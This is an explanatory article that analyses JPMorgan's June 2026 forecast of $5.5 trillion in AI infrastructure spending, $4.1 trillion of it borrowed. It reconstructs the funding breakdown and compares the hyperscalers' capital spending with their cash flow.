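# JPMorgan's June 2026 estimate that AI infrastructure will need $4.1 trillion of debt

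## What did JPMorgan estimate, and what do its terms mean?

In June 2026, credit strategists at JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, forecast that companies would spend about $5.5 trillion on infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) through 2030 and would borrow about $4.1 trillion of that amount. The infrastructure is mainly data centers, which are large buildings full of computers that train AI models and run them for users, and their chips and power equipment. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud computing and data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. For years these companies could pay for construction with the cash their businesses earned. If JPMorgan is right, debt will fund about three-quarters of the spending through 2030.

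### The note and its coverage

JPMorgan sent the forecast to clients on Tuesday, 16 June, in a note from a team under the strategist Tarek Hamid. The public knows about it through press reports, including one from the news site Benzinga and two from Chinese financial sites. 东方财富网's *摩根大通：与AI相关的债券发行预计未来数年将保持火热* (2026) appeared on 16 June, and 金融界's *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026) followed on 17 June with a fuller account of where the money would come from.

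The bank repeated the figures in its midyear outlook, released on 24 June according to *AI spending boom accelerates as Big Tech pours trillions into infrastructure* (Estrada, 2026). Fortune magazine ran several pieces on the outlook. *Micron drives global tech stock rally* (Edwards, 2026) quoted Hamid and his colleague Nathaniel Rosenbaum, who described the $5.5 trillion as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money that companies spend on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) also gave the $4.1 trillion figure.

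Bloomberg's *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025) covered an earlier forecast that Hamid's team made in November 2025. The June note raised that forecast's spending total from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. JPMorgan has since updated its numbers again. In November 2026, 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026) reported that the bank put the cost of construction from 2027 to 2031 at $7 trillion.

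Press accounts differ on whose spending the $5.5 trillion covers. 金融界 attributed all of it to hyperscalers, while Estrada described it as total global capital spending related to AI. The wider description fits better, because the bank also expected data center and chip companies to borrow outside the high-grade bond market, where the hyperscalers raise their money.

The figures are approximate. The midyear outlook put hyperscaler capex for 2026 at $650 billion, while an undated article on the website of J.P. Morgan, the bank's investment banking brand, put it at $697 billion. The two differ by about 7 percent for a single year, and the forecast runs to the end of 2030. The bank also does business in this market, and says it arranged $9.6 billion of construction loans for one campus in Abilene, Texas.

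### Future borrowing, not existing debt

The $4.1 trillion is a forecast of what companies will borrow. It is easy to confuse with figures for what they already owe, some of which also come from JPMorgan. According to Bloomberg's *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025), the bank's analysts counted $1.2 trillion of outstanding high-grade debt in October 2025 at 75 companies with close ties to AI. They included Apple and the electric utility Duke Energy, so the total must have included a lot of borrowing unrelated to data centers.

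A narrower JPMorgan count, published in August 2026, covered 31 issuers that finance AI and data centers. ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026) put their debt at more than $576 billion in bonds and $5 billion in loans to lower-rated borrowers. The $4.1 trillion forecast implies borrowing about seven times that total by the end of 2030.

The comparison is inexact, partly because press accounts of the June note give an end date for the estimate but no start date, so bonds that companies sold early in 2026 may or may not be included. Borrowers will also have repaid some of the $4.1 trillion before the end of 2030, so they could then owe less than they raised.

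### What the money buys

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, calculates that a typical campus for training AI models costs roughly $8.2 billion. The industry measures such sites by the electricity they draw, and this one draws 200 megawatts, about as much as 170,000 average American households.

| Part of the campus | Cost | Share of total |
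|---|---|---|
| Data center building | $2.2 billion | 27% |
| Added power infrastructure, such as substations and grid connections | $0.4 billion | 5% |
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | 68% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | 100% |

The building figure comes from a construction cost of about $11 million per megawatt, which Van Nieuwerburgh gave in a March 2026 draft of the same paper. For the computing equipment, the March draft assumed that 70 percent of the site's capacity, or 140 megawatts, would go to AI chips costing $40 million per megawatt. In the September version, cooling and other overheads use part of the 200 megawatts, leaving about 167 for computers. That is enough for some 1,170 racks (cabinets) of Nvidia's AI chips, which cost around $4 million each, or about $4.7 billion in total. Networking, storage and control equipment account for most of the remaining equipment cost.

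A campus at this price costs $41 million per megawatt, or about $41 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). At that rate, JPMorgan's $5.5 trillion would pay for about 134 gigawatts, or about 670 campuses of this size. JPMorgan did not make this calculation, which is only meant to give a sense of scale.

Chips also wear out or become outdated much sooner than the buildings around them. Hamid told clients that graphics processing units (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) and other AI chips could grow from roughly 50 percent of annual spending to 60 percent by 2030, according to *The AI trade could shift back in Nvidia's favor. Here's why* (2026). He distinguished them from "data center box capex", his term for the more general infrastructure. His share for chips is lower than the 68 percent in the table, probably because the table also includes networking and storage equipment.

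Hamid expected financing for data centers to level off around 2028 while financing for chips kept growing into 2030, partly because owners would have to replace old chips. Some of the $5.5 trillion would therefore go to keeping existing sites up to date. The difference in lifespan also matters to lenders, because a chip may lose most of its value within a few years, while a building can plausibly earn rent for the 15 years that a long loan may run.

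### Cash, equity and debt

A company can pay for a data center with cash from its business, new money from its owners, or borrowed money.

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before it pays for capex. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. A company with $100 billion of operating cash flow and $80 billion of capex has $20 billion left for dividends, acquisitions or savings. If it raises capex to $120 billion, it is $20 billion short and has to draw on savings, sell shares or borrow. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections that the five hyperscalers' combined capex will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026.

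Equity is money a company raises by selling new shares, with no promise to pay it back. The sale leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. Shareholders profit if the investment succeeds and take the first losses if it fails. J.P. Morgan describes equity in AI infrastructure as the capital that absorbs risks lenders are reluctant to take, such as chips becoming obsolete or customers arriving later than planned.

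Taking on debt doesn't change who owns a company, but the company must pay interest and repay the money on fixed dates. Debt includes loans from banks or funds, and bonds, which many investors can buy and resell. Some instruments combine features of debt and equity. In April 2026 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, raised $3.5 billion through convertible notes, which are bonds that investors can exchange for shares, and $1.75 billion through ordinary notes.

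In JPMorgan's forecast, cash from the business and new equity together supply about $1.4 trillion, and debt supplies the other $4.1 trillion.

### Credit ratings and spreads

Rating agencies, of which S&P Global, Moody's and Fitch are the largest, grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay their debts. S&P's grades run from AAA down to D, for default. Bonds from issuers rated BBB- or better are called investment-grade, or high-grade. Bonds from issuers rated lower are called high-yield, or junk among traders. The market for high-yield bonds and for loans to such borrowers is called leveraged finance. The line between investment-grade and high-yield matters because many insurers and pension funds limit how much high-yield debt they hold.

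All five hyperscalers had investment-grade ratings when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote his March draft. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of AI models, had no public rating, and he argued that they could not have supported financing on this scale alone. They get computing capacity through agreements with hyperscalers, and so in effect rely on the hyperscalers' good credit.

Investors are paid for credit risk through the spread, the extra yield a bond pays over a government bond of similar maturity. They measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the US government pays 4.5 percent and a company pays 5.5 percent, the company's spread is 100 basis points. JPMorgan put the spread on the debt of its 75 AI-related companies at 74 basis points in October 2025, according to The Standard's *AI related debt hits US12 trillion*. At that spread, a company borrowing $1 billion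 would pay $7.4 million a year more than the government would.

Spreads widen when investors think default is more likely, or when companies offer more bonds than investors readily want. Both happened in the summer of 2026, as 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026) reported. S&P cut Oracle's rating, and Oracle's spread came close to junk-bond levels. Some other hyperscalers' spreads widened by about 15 basis points after the market absorbed roughly $75 billion of extra bonds in June and July, and the JPMorgan strategist Erica Spear said that investors were worrying more about future supply than about the companies' basic credit quality. Wider spreads make new borrowing more expensive but do not change the interest on a company's older bonds, most of which pay a fixed rate.

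### Corporate debt and project debt

Lenders can finance AI infrastructure by lending to a whole company or to a single site. With corporate debt, the company owes the money out of its general funds. If Amazon sells a bond to build a data center that then stands empty, Amazon still has to repay the bond. J.P. Morgan cites speed and flexibility as advantages for the borrower, which can spend the money on buildings, chips or power.

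Project debt is repaid from the income of one data center. Developers usually set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that owns the site, collects the rent and owes the debt. If the rent stops, lenders can normally seize the site but have little or no claim on the developer's other assets. So they study the lease closely, base the loan's size on the expected rent, and ask for stricter protections than they would when lending to a large company.

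Hut 8, a data center developer, raised $4.25 billion this way in June 2026 for its Beacon Point site in Texas, with J.P. Morgan leading the sale. A tenant with a high investment-grade rating had already signed a 15-year lease for the entire site, under which it also pays taxes, insurance and maintenance. The bonds had a spread of 165 basis points, or about $70 million a year in interest above the government's rate. J.P. Morgan called this the lowest spread on record for a data center construction bond, but it was more than twice the 74 basis points that the 75 AI-related companies had paid the previous October. The comparison is rough because the dates differ, but it suggests that investors charge extra for a single unfinished site even when the tenant is creditworthy.

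Project debt can also come from private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make directly to borrowers, outside the banks and the public bond market. These lenders can tailor the terms to an unusual project, but their loans are harder to resell and less information about them is public.

Securitization means pooling rents or loan payments, often from several properties, and selling bonds that those payments repay. It lets a data center owner raise money against future rent, while the investors who buy the bonds take on the risk that tenants stop paying.

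### Loan-to-cost

The loan-to-cost ratio is the share of a project's construction cost that borrowed money pays for. For example, if a data center costs $1 billion to build, and lenders provide $850 million and the owners provide $150 million, the ratio is 85 percent. If the owners later have to sell the data center for $900 million, they lose $100 million and the lenders get all their money back, leaving interest aside. If it sells for only $800 million, the owners lose their whole $150 million and the lenders lose $50 million.

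A higher loan-to-cost ratio also raises a debt forecast, even if the projects themselves don't change. At 80 percent, lenders would have provided $800 million for the same project, $50 million less than at 85 percent. Estrada reported that JPMorgan cited higher loan-to-cost ratios when it raised its estimate of AI debt to $4.1 trillion.

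## How did JPMorgan arrive at $4.1 trillion?

JPMorgan seems to have estimated what AI infrastructure will cost through 2030, subtracted the money companies could get from their own cash, from shareholders and from public debt markets, and assigned the rest to private lenders. The bank has not published its model, but press reports give enough figures to reconstruct most of the arithmetic.

### The six sources of money

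金融界 gave the fullest breakdown of the June note, with six sources of funds. Structured products are mainly securitizations, and alternative capital is mainly private credit.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds | $2.1 trillion |
| Leveraged finance | $350 billion |
| Structured products | $300 billion |
| Alternative capital | $1.4 trillion |
| **Sum of the four sources above** | **$4.15 trillion** |
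| Internal cash flow | $1 trillion |
| New equity | $400 billion |
| **Sum of all six sources** | **$5.55 trillion** |

The first four sources add up to almost exactly the $4.1 trillion that JPMorgan expects companies to borrow, which suggests the bank counted alternative capital as debt. Without it, bonds, loans and structured products come to $2.75 trillion. The match doesn't prove this, because alternative capital could include money that isn't an ordinary loan. In November 2025, for example, Hamid's team thought governments might help fill the same gap, and governments can give grants as well as loans.

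Both sums are $50 billion higher than the headline figures, probably because of rounding. 金融界 described alternative capital as the amount still needed after the other sources contributed. Subtracting the other five sources from $5.5 trillion leaves $1.35 trillion, which rounds to $1.4 trillion. With $1.35 trillion in the table, both sums match the headline figures exactly.

If alternative capital is a remainder, the $1.4 trillion is weak evidence of how much private lenders are able or willing to lend, and any error in the other figures changes it. If construction costs 10 percent more than JPMorgan expects, an extra $550 billion, and the other five sources supply no more than before, the need for alternative capital would rise by about 40 percent, to $1.9 trillion, and total debt would rise to $4.65 trillion.

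The most important assumption in the table is probably that $1 trillion will come from internal cash flow, or $200 billion a year over five years. But the hyperscalers were already spending about $500 billion a year on capex in late 2025, out of roughly $700 billion that their businesses brought in, according to InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025). If they paid $500 billion a year in cash for AI infrastructure, they would supply $2.5 trillion over five years, and the need for debt would fall to $2.6 trillion.

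That comparison somewhat overstates the case, since part of their capex goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Still, the debt forecast depends on companies choosing to borrow when they could use more of their own cash. JPMorgan has since shifted toward expecting them to use more of it. 中财网 reported that the bank's November 2026 revision called for $2.9 trillion of equity over the following five years, mostly from the companies' own cash flow.

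### What changed after November 2025

Hamid's team made its first forecast in a note dated 10 November 2025. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the bank's investment arm, cites the note as *AI Capex – Financing the Investment Cycle*. The table compares the note's figures with those from June 2026.

| | November 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $5.1 trillion | $5.5 trillion | +$0.4 trillion |
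| Investment-grade bonds | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion | +$0.6 trillion |
| Leveraged finance | $0.15 trillion | $0.35 trillion | +$0.2 trillion |
| Securitizations and other structured products | Up to $0.2 trillion | $0.3 trillion | +$0.1 trillion |
| Private credit and other alternative capital | $1.4 trillion | $1.4 trillion | None |
| Sum of the four debt sources | $3.25 trillion | $4.15 trillion | +$0.9 trillion |
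| Companies' own cash and new equity | About $1.85 trillion | $1.4 trillion | –$0.45 trillion |

Two of the November figures are calculations. InvestmentNews reported securitizations of up to $40 billion a year, which comes to at most $200 billion over five years. The $1.85 trillion of cash and equity is the $5.1 trillion minus the four debt sources.

JPMorgan's spending forecast rose by $0.4 trillion between November and June, while its debt forecast rose by about $0.9 trillion. Debt rose more because JPMorgan also cut its estimate of the companies' own contribution by about $450 billion. In November the strategists expected the largest part of the funding to come from the hyperscalers themselves, but by June they expected it to come from the investment-grade bond market.

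Debt was about 64 percent of projected spending in the November estimate and 75 percent in the June estimate. At 64 percent, the $5.5 trillion of spending projected in June would have required about $3.5 trillion of debt, or $250 billion more than in November. The larger part of the increase, about $600 billion, comes from the higher share of debt.

JPMorgan may have raised its forecast partly because bond sales after its November note were growing faster than it had expected, though press accounts do not describe its reasoning in that much detail. 金融界 reported that companies had sold more than $300 billion of bonds connected with AI and data centers since the November forecast, or more than $40 billion a month. The November figures for bonds, leveraged finance and securitizations averaged about $31 billion a month over five years, while the June figures average about $46 billion.

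### Capacity and cost per gigawatt

In November, JPMorgan's base case was that companies would build 122 gigawatts of data center capacity from 2026 through 2030. Dividing $5.1 trillion by 122 gigawatts gives a cost of about $42 billion per gigawatt, including the chips.

This is very close to the $41 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh calculated from the prices of buildings, power equipment and computers. The agreement makes the 122 gigawatts and the $5.1 trillion more believable. It would be stronger evidence if the two estimates were fully independent, but both must depend heavily on Nvidia's chip prices.

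The annual figures in the November forecast also fit. JPMorgan expected funding needs to rise from about $700 billion in 2026 to more than $1.4 trillion in 2030. If they rose by the same amount each year, they would total $5.25 trillion over the five years, slightly above the published total.

Press accounts of the June note do not report a capacity figure or a cost per gigawatt for the $5.5 trillion. Estrada wrote that the increase from $5.1 trillion partly reflected a larger expansion of capacity. The June total therefore presumably covers more than 122 gigawatts, which would put the cost below $45 billion per gigawatt. The bank's November 2026 revision, for 2027 through 2031, works out to about $46 billion per gigawatt.

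Small differences in the cost per gigawatt have a large effect on the debt forecast. Over 122 gigawatts, each extra $1 billion per gigawatt adds $122 billion to total spending. In November 2025, JPMorgan said total spending would be at least $5 trillion and could reach $7 trillion. If $7 trillion paid for the same 122 gigawatts, each would cost about $57 billion.

The forecast starts from how much the industry can build. According to InvestmentNews, the analysts thought only physical constraints, such as computing resources, land and energy, would limit demand for data centers. They separately calculated that a 10 percent return on the investment would require about $650 billion of revenue a year, equivalent to $35 a month from every iPhone user. J.P. Morgan Asset Management called this a high bar, though possibly a feasible one. If companies doubted they could earn that much, they could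 stop building well before they ran out of land or electricity, and would then need less debt.

### Why 85 percent of cost becomes 75 percent of spending

News coverage linked the $4.1 trillion to the loan-to-cost ratios of data center projects. 东方财富网 reported that loans covered 85 percent of project costs on average. It added that this high ratio could push total AI spending to $5.5 trillion by the end of 2030, with $4.1 trillion of that funded by debt. Estrada put the average above 85 percent and said some projects exceeded 90 percent.

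These numbers are inconsistent if the ratio applies to all spending. Eighty-five percent of $5.5 trillion is about $4.7 trillion, which is $600 billion more than JPMorgan forecast. That would leave only about $800 billion for companies to pay from their own funds, less than the $1 trillion the bank expected from internal cash flow alone.

The 85 percent probably describes only sites that developers build with project debt. A hyperscaler's corporate bond has no comparable loan-to-cost ratio, because the company can spread the money over many sites and purchases.

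JPMorgan's breakdown can be split along these lines by assuming that all the investment-grade bonds are corporate debt, which hyperscalers combine with their internal cash flow, and that developers borrow everything else and supply the new equity. The table uses $1.35 trillion for alternative capital so that the figures add up to $5.5 trillion.

| Type of spending | Debt | Cash or equity | Total | Debt as share of total |
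|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with their own debt | $2.0 trillion | $0.4 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 83% |
| Spending from company funds | $2.1 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $3.1 trillion | 68% |
| All spending | $4.1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $5.5 trillion | 75% |

In this reconstruction, debt covers 83 percent of project costs, close to the reported average. It covers a smaller share of what companies spend from their general funds, which lowers the overall share to 75 percent.

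This division is inferred from the reported totals, and the real one is messier. Some project bonds are rated investment grade, so part of the $2.1 trillion probably belongs in the first row. Some leveraged finance is corporate debt, including the ordinary notes that CoreWeave sold in April 2026. Hyperscalers may also issue some of the new equity. An average of 85 percent for projects is compatible with 75 percent overall, but JPMorgan may not have divided the spending this way.

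The ratio seems to apply mainly to buildings and power equipment. Directly after the loan-to-cost ratios, Estrada's article gives the example of a $15 million investment per megawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the building and its added power infrastructure cost about $13 million per megawatt, while a campus with its computers costs $41 million. An investment of $15 million is therefore too small to include many AI chips.

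Hamid's division of spending is consistent with this reading. In it, chips account for 50 to 60 percent of annual spending, which leaves 40 to 50 percent for everything else. The $2.4 trillion of projects in the reconstruction falls within that range, at 44 percent of the total. Lenders could be financing most of the cost of the buildings while the tenants pay for the chips inside them, although companies such as CoreWeave also borrow to buy chips.

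东方财富网 reported that high loan-to-cost ratios could raise total spending as well as debt. A higher ratio lets developers build more with the same equity. A developer with $150 million of equity can build a $750 million project if lenders cover 80 percent of the cost, and a $1 billion project if they cover 85 percent. The developer's debt rises from $600 million to $850 million. A small change in the ratio can therefore have a large effect on construction, provided that developers have enough sites, power and tenants.

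Higher ratios can't easily explain the whole increase in JPMorgan's debt forecast, though the bank cited them as a reason. On $2.4 trillion of projects, a rise from 80 to 85 percent would add only $120 billion of debt if construction stayed the same. The ratio would have had to rise from 60 to 85 percent to account for the roughly $600 billion that came from a higher debt share. Press reports don't include the ratio JPMorgan assumed in November, but a rise that large seems unlikely, especially since investment-grade bonds, many of them corporate debt, account for two-thirds of the increase in borrowing. JPMorgan may also have used the term loosely for the debt share of all AI spending, which did rise from 64 to 75 percent.

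### What the forecast counts

Press accounts differ on whether the $5.5 trillion covers only hyperscalers or all AI infrastructure. If it covers only hyperscalers, a few highly rated companies would be responsible for most of the $4.1 trillion, directly or through the leases they sign. If it covers all AI infrastructure, developers and chip companies with weaker credit would owe more of it.

Jackson and Liu (2026) support the broader reading in *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* They reached roughly $5 trillion through 2030 only by adding data center developers and semiconductor investment to the hyperscalers' spending. They expected investment-grade markets to finance about $2 trillion of this, close to the $2.1 trillion in the June note. But they work for J.P. Morgan Asset Management, part of the same bank, and may have used the strategists' figures, so their estimate only weakly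 confirms the numbers themselves.

JPMorgan's forecasts for the hyperscalers cast some doubt on the broader reading. The bank expected their capex to reach $650 billion in 2026 and exceed $1.1 trillion in 2027. If it then stayed at $1.1 trillion a year through 2030, the five-year total would be $5.05 trillion, leaving only $450 billion of the $5.5 trillion for every other company. Either the $5.5 trillion excludes some hyperscaler capex that has little to do with AI, or JPMorgan expected hyperscaler capex to stop growing soon after 2027. It is unclear from press accounts of the June note which is correct.

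Refinancing is another source of uncertainty. Jackson and Liu point out that developers often pay for construction with bank loans or high-yield debt, and that many will replace this debt with investment-grade bonds once the data centers are finished and earning rent. Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion from a bank to build a data center and later sells $1 billion of bonds to repay the loan. The developer has raised $2 billion of debt for one data center but owes only $1 billion.

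JPMorgan's six sources add up to the cost of construction, so the bank presumably counted a project once even if bonds later replaced its loans. In that case, investors would have to buy more than $2.1 trillion of investment-grade bonds, because the refinancing bonds would be additional. If the $2.1 trillion already includes refinancing, less of it is available for new construction, and more than $1.4 trillion of alternative capital is needed.

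Estrada's account also conflicts with the breakdown on alternative capital. She wrote that alternative channels would remain relatively small, but JPMorgan's figure of $1.4 trillion is a quarter of all the funding. Her remark follows bond forecasts for 2026, so it may refer to that year alone. If it doesn't, her article or 金融界's is wrong about the size of private lending.

Press accounts of the June note give no range for the $4.1 trillion, but JPMorgan's published figures imply a wide one. Borrowing 64 percent of $5 trillion, the low end of the November spending range, would mean $3.2 trillion of debt. Borrowing 75 percent of $7 trillion, the high end, would mean $5.2 trillion. JPMorgan did not publish this debt range, and the true uncertainty is probably greater, because the share borrowed could fall below 64 percent or rise above 75 percent.

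### JPMorgan's interest in the market

JPMorgan earns fees from arranging the kind of borrowing its strategists forecast. Three deals that it describes on its website, the Abilene loans, the Hut 8 bond and CoreWeave's sale of notes, total $19.1 billion. The bank was the sole underwriter of the Abilene loans, meaning that it alone committed to provide the money before passing any of the loans on to other lenders. It had a leading role in the other two deals.

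Fees vary by type of debt and by borrower. For example, an average fee of 0.5 percent on $4.1 trillion of borrowing would bring banks about $20 billion. John Servidea, who co-heads investment-grade finance at J.P. Morgan, called AI financing "the biggest secular theme in our professional lifetimes."

This gives the bank a reason to present heavy borrowing as normal and the market as healthy, but it does not necessarily give the strategists a reason to exaggerate the amount of debt. Investors who expect many new bonds may demand wider spreads, which would make borrowing more expensive for JPMorgan's corporate clients. The November note also warned of a repeat of the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies built too many fiber-optic networks and many later defaulted. It predicted "spectacular winners" in AI and probably "equally spectacular losers."

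JPMorgan's conflict of interest matters most for the parts of the forecast that outsiders can't easily check. Anyone can compare its cost per gigawatt with Van Nieuwerburgh's, which is nearly the same. The split between cash and debt is harder to check because it depends on decisions that companies have not yet made, and JPMorgan's bankers advise some of those companies on how to raise money.

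## Why would profitable companies borrow instead of using their cash?

The hyperscalers earn large profits, but in 2026 their spending on data centers and chips overtook the cash their businesses bring in, so most now need outside money to carry out their plans. But JPMorgan expects them to borrow much more than this shortfall, and some still hold plenty of cash, which suggests that part of the borrowing is a choice.

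### Spending has overtaken cash flow

In 2020 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent about $97 billion on capex between them, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. In 2025 they spent more than $400 billion, and he cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, fitted growth trends to the five companies' capex and operating cash flow, using quarterly filings covering the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew by about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow by about 23 percent. Epoch AI calculated that if both trends continued, capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter depending on where the cash flow trend starts.

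That was about right. After the companies reported third-quarter results, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five biggest technology companies were spending more than their operations could cover.

A company can make a profit and still run short of cash, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is in use. If a company pays $6 billion for chips that it expects to use for six years, its free cash flow falls by $6 billion at once, but its profit falls by only $1 billion in each of those years. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

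JPMorgan expected the gap to widen. In June, Estrada reported, the bank projected that the hyperscalers' operating cash flow would pass $900 billion in 2027 and their capex would exceed $1.1 trillion. The shortfall would be about $200 billion, though this is approximate because both figures are minimums. Capex would be about 122 percent of cash flow. Extending Epoch AI's trends to mid-2027 gives about 130 percent, so JPMorgan was assuming that the gap would grow a little more slowly than before.

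The $200 billion shortfall doesn't include dividends or share buybacks, which companies also pay for in cash. Microsoft returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the three months to September 2026, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. At that rate, a year of Microsoft's payments alone would raise the shortfall to about $240 billion.

Spending plans have also grown since June, when JPMorgan expected hyperscaler capex of $650 billion in 2026. The companies' own plans now total roughly $800 billion. For 2027, analysts on average expect $1.2 trillion of spending on technology infrastructure, according to Melissa Otto of S&P Global, quoted in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). If the hyperscalers spent that much and their cash flow matched JPMorgan's forecast of $900 billion, they would be $300 billion short. But Otto's total may include other companies, and cash flow could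 beat the forecast.

### How the five companies differ

The combined figures hide large differences between companies. The latest quarter in the table ended in September 2026 for every company except Oracle, whose quarter ended in August.

| Company | Capex in latest quarter | Capex as share of revenue | Free cash flow | Planned capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | 49% | Positive | About $170 billion for the year |
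| Meta | $34.9 billion | 54% | –$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion in 2026 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 40% | –$9.1 billion | $200 billion in 2026, $300 billion in 2027 |
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | 38% | –$42.4 billion over 12 months | $220 billion in 2026 |
| Oracle | $28.5 billion | 147% | –$5.4 billion | $90–95 billion in the fiscal year to May 2027 |

The companies don't all define capex the same way. Microsoft's figure includes new finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat as purchases, and Meta's guidance includes repayments on such leases, as EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) noted.

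Microsoft is in the strongest position. Unlike its rivals, it was still generating free cash flow in the September quarter, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), and it spent about $5.5 billion less on capex than analysts had predicted. 陆's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026) reported that the company expects to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter. If Epoch AI's trends continue, Microsoft's capex would not overtake its cash flow until about the third quarter of 2028.

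Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026, then turned negative in the third, at minus $2.1 billion. Meta also had more than $82 billion in cash and securities that it could easily sell (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). That would cover shortfalls of $2.1 billion a quarter for almost ten years. But Meta says it will continue "investing aggressively", and it may have other uses for the money. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in data privacy penalties, about 30 percent of its cash and securities. Meta plans to appeal.

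Alphabet's shortfall is bigger and growing faster. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter, against capex of $51.4 billion (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow*, 2026). *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that capex should reach $300 billion in 2027. Four quarters of cash flow at the latest rate would be about $169 billion. Even if that grew by 23 percent, the rate in Epoch AI's trend, Alphabet would have about $208 billion and would need another $92 billion, close to half of the $200 billion shortfall that JPMorgan's June figures imply for all the hyperscalers.

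Free cash flow turned negative at both Alphabet and Meta in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's trends had implied that this would happen three quarters later at Alphabet and a year later at Meta. This suggests that spending has sped up since the spring, though one quarter can be unusual and a sustained change would be stronger evidence.

Amazon has the largest shortfall in dollars. Its operating cash flow rose 29 percent to $168.3 billion in the year to September, but it spent $42.4 billion more than that (Amazon, 2026). A year earlier it had $14.8 billion left over. Chief executive Andy Jassy expects capex of $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Some of this pays for robots and satellites. Jassy told investors that Amazon could afford the plan and that capex would rise significantly in 2027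 (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). If operating cash flow grew by another 29 percent, it would reach about $217 billion, about $3 billion less than the capex expected for 2026. Amazon would need other sources of money to cover that gap and any further increase in capex.

Oracle is the least able to fund its spending from its own cash. Its quarterly capex rose from $8.5 billion to about $28 billion in a year, reaching six times its quarterly net income of $4.7 billion, according to 金融界's *甲骨文AI云狂飙121%，自由现金流却负了50亿！* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) put its free cash flow at minus $5.4 billion. These figures imply that operations brought in about $23 billion, more than the quarter's revenue of $19.3 billion. Customers probably paid Oracle in advance for computing it has yet to deliver, although Oracle may also have used a smaller, net capex figure to calculate free cash flow, in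 which case operations brought in less.

Advance payments are becoming a regular way for Oracle to raise money. 龙 reported in *甲骨文电话会* that Oracle signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts during the quarter that it won't have to finance, because customers will pay early or bring their own hardware. Oracle plans $90 billion to $95 billion of capex for the fiscal year but says its net cash spending will be at most $70 billion. A prepayment is a bit like a loan, but Oracle owes the customer computing and usually doesn't have to return cash on a fixed date.

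### Choice or necessity?

In June, JPMorgan's analysts described the borrowing as largely a choice. Estrada reported that companies were using debt while conditions were favorable and could pay it down later. According to 东方财富网, the bank also suspected that companies were borrowing heavily to keep a lot of cash on hand in case the economy weakened and borrowing costs jumped.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, gave a different explanation. In *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS Bulletin from January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) argued that the companies' investment needs had outgrown their cash flow. The hyperscalers had long carried less debt than other American companies because their businesses generated enough cash to pay for what they built, but the economists wrote that AI infrastructure was now "testing the limits" of that approach.

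The BIS economists' evidence in January was weaker than it may sound. They pointed out that the companies' free cash flow had fallen below their capex. But free cash flow is what remains after capex, so this only means capex was taking more than half of operating cash flow. A company with $100 billion of operating cash flow and $60 billion of capex has $40 billion of free cash flow, less than its capex, and doesn't need to borrow. As late as September, Stephanie Aliaga of J.P. Morgan Asset Management said the hyperscalers' cash flow still roughly covered their capex, according to 智通财经's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元* (2026). The results published in October support the BIS economists much better than the figures they had in January.

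Alphabet raised much more in the third quarter than it was short. Rijo reported that it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock, a total of $41.1 billion, when its shortfall was $9.1 billion. This looks like evidence for JPMorgan's view that companies don't borrow only out of necessity, but Alphabet also seems to have been borrowing a few months ahead of need. To meet its plan for 2026, it had to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion on capex in the fourth quarter. If operations again brought in about $42 billion, it would be short by another $21 billion to $31 billion, and the money it raised would just about cover both quarters. However, it also had a large reserve from the $84.8 billion of equity it had raised in June.

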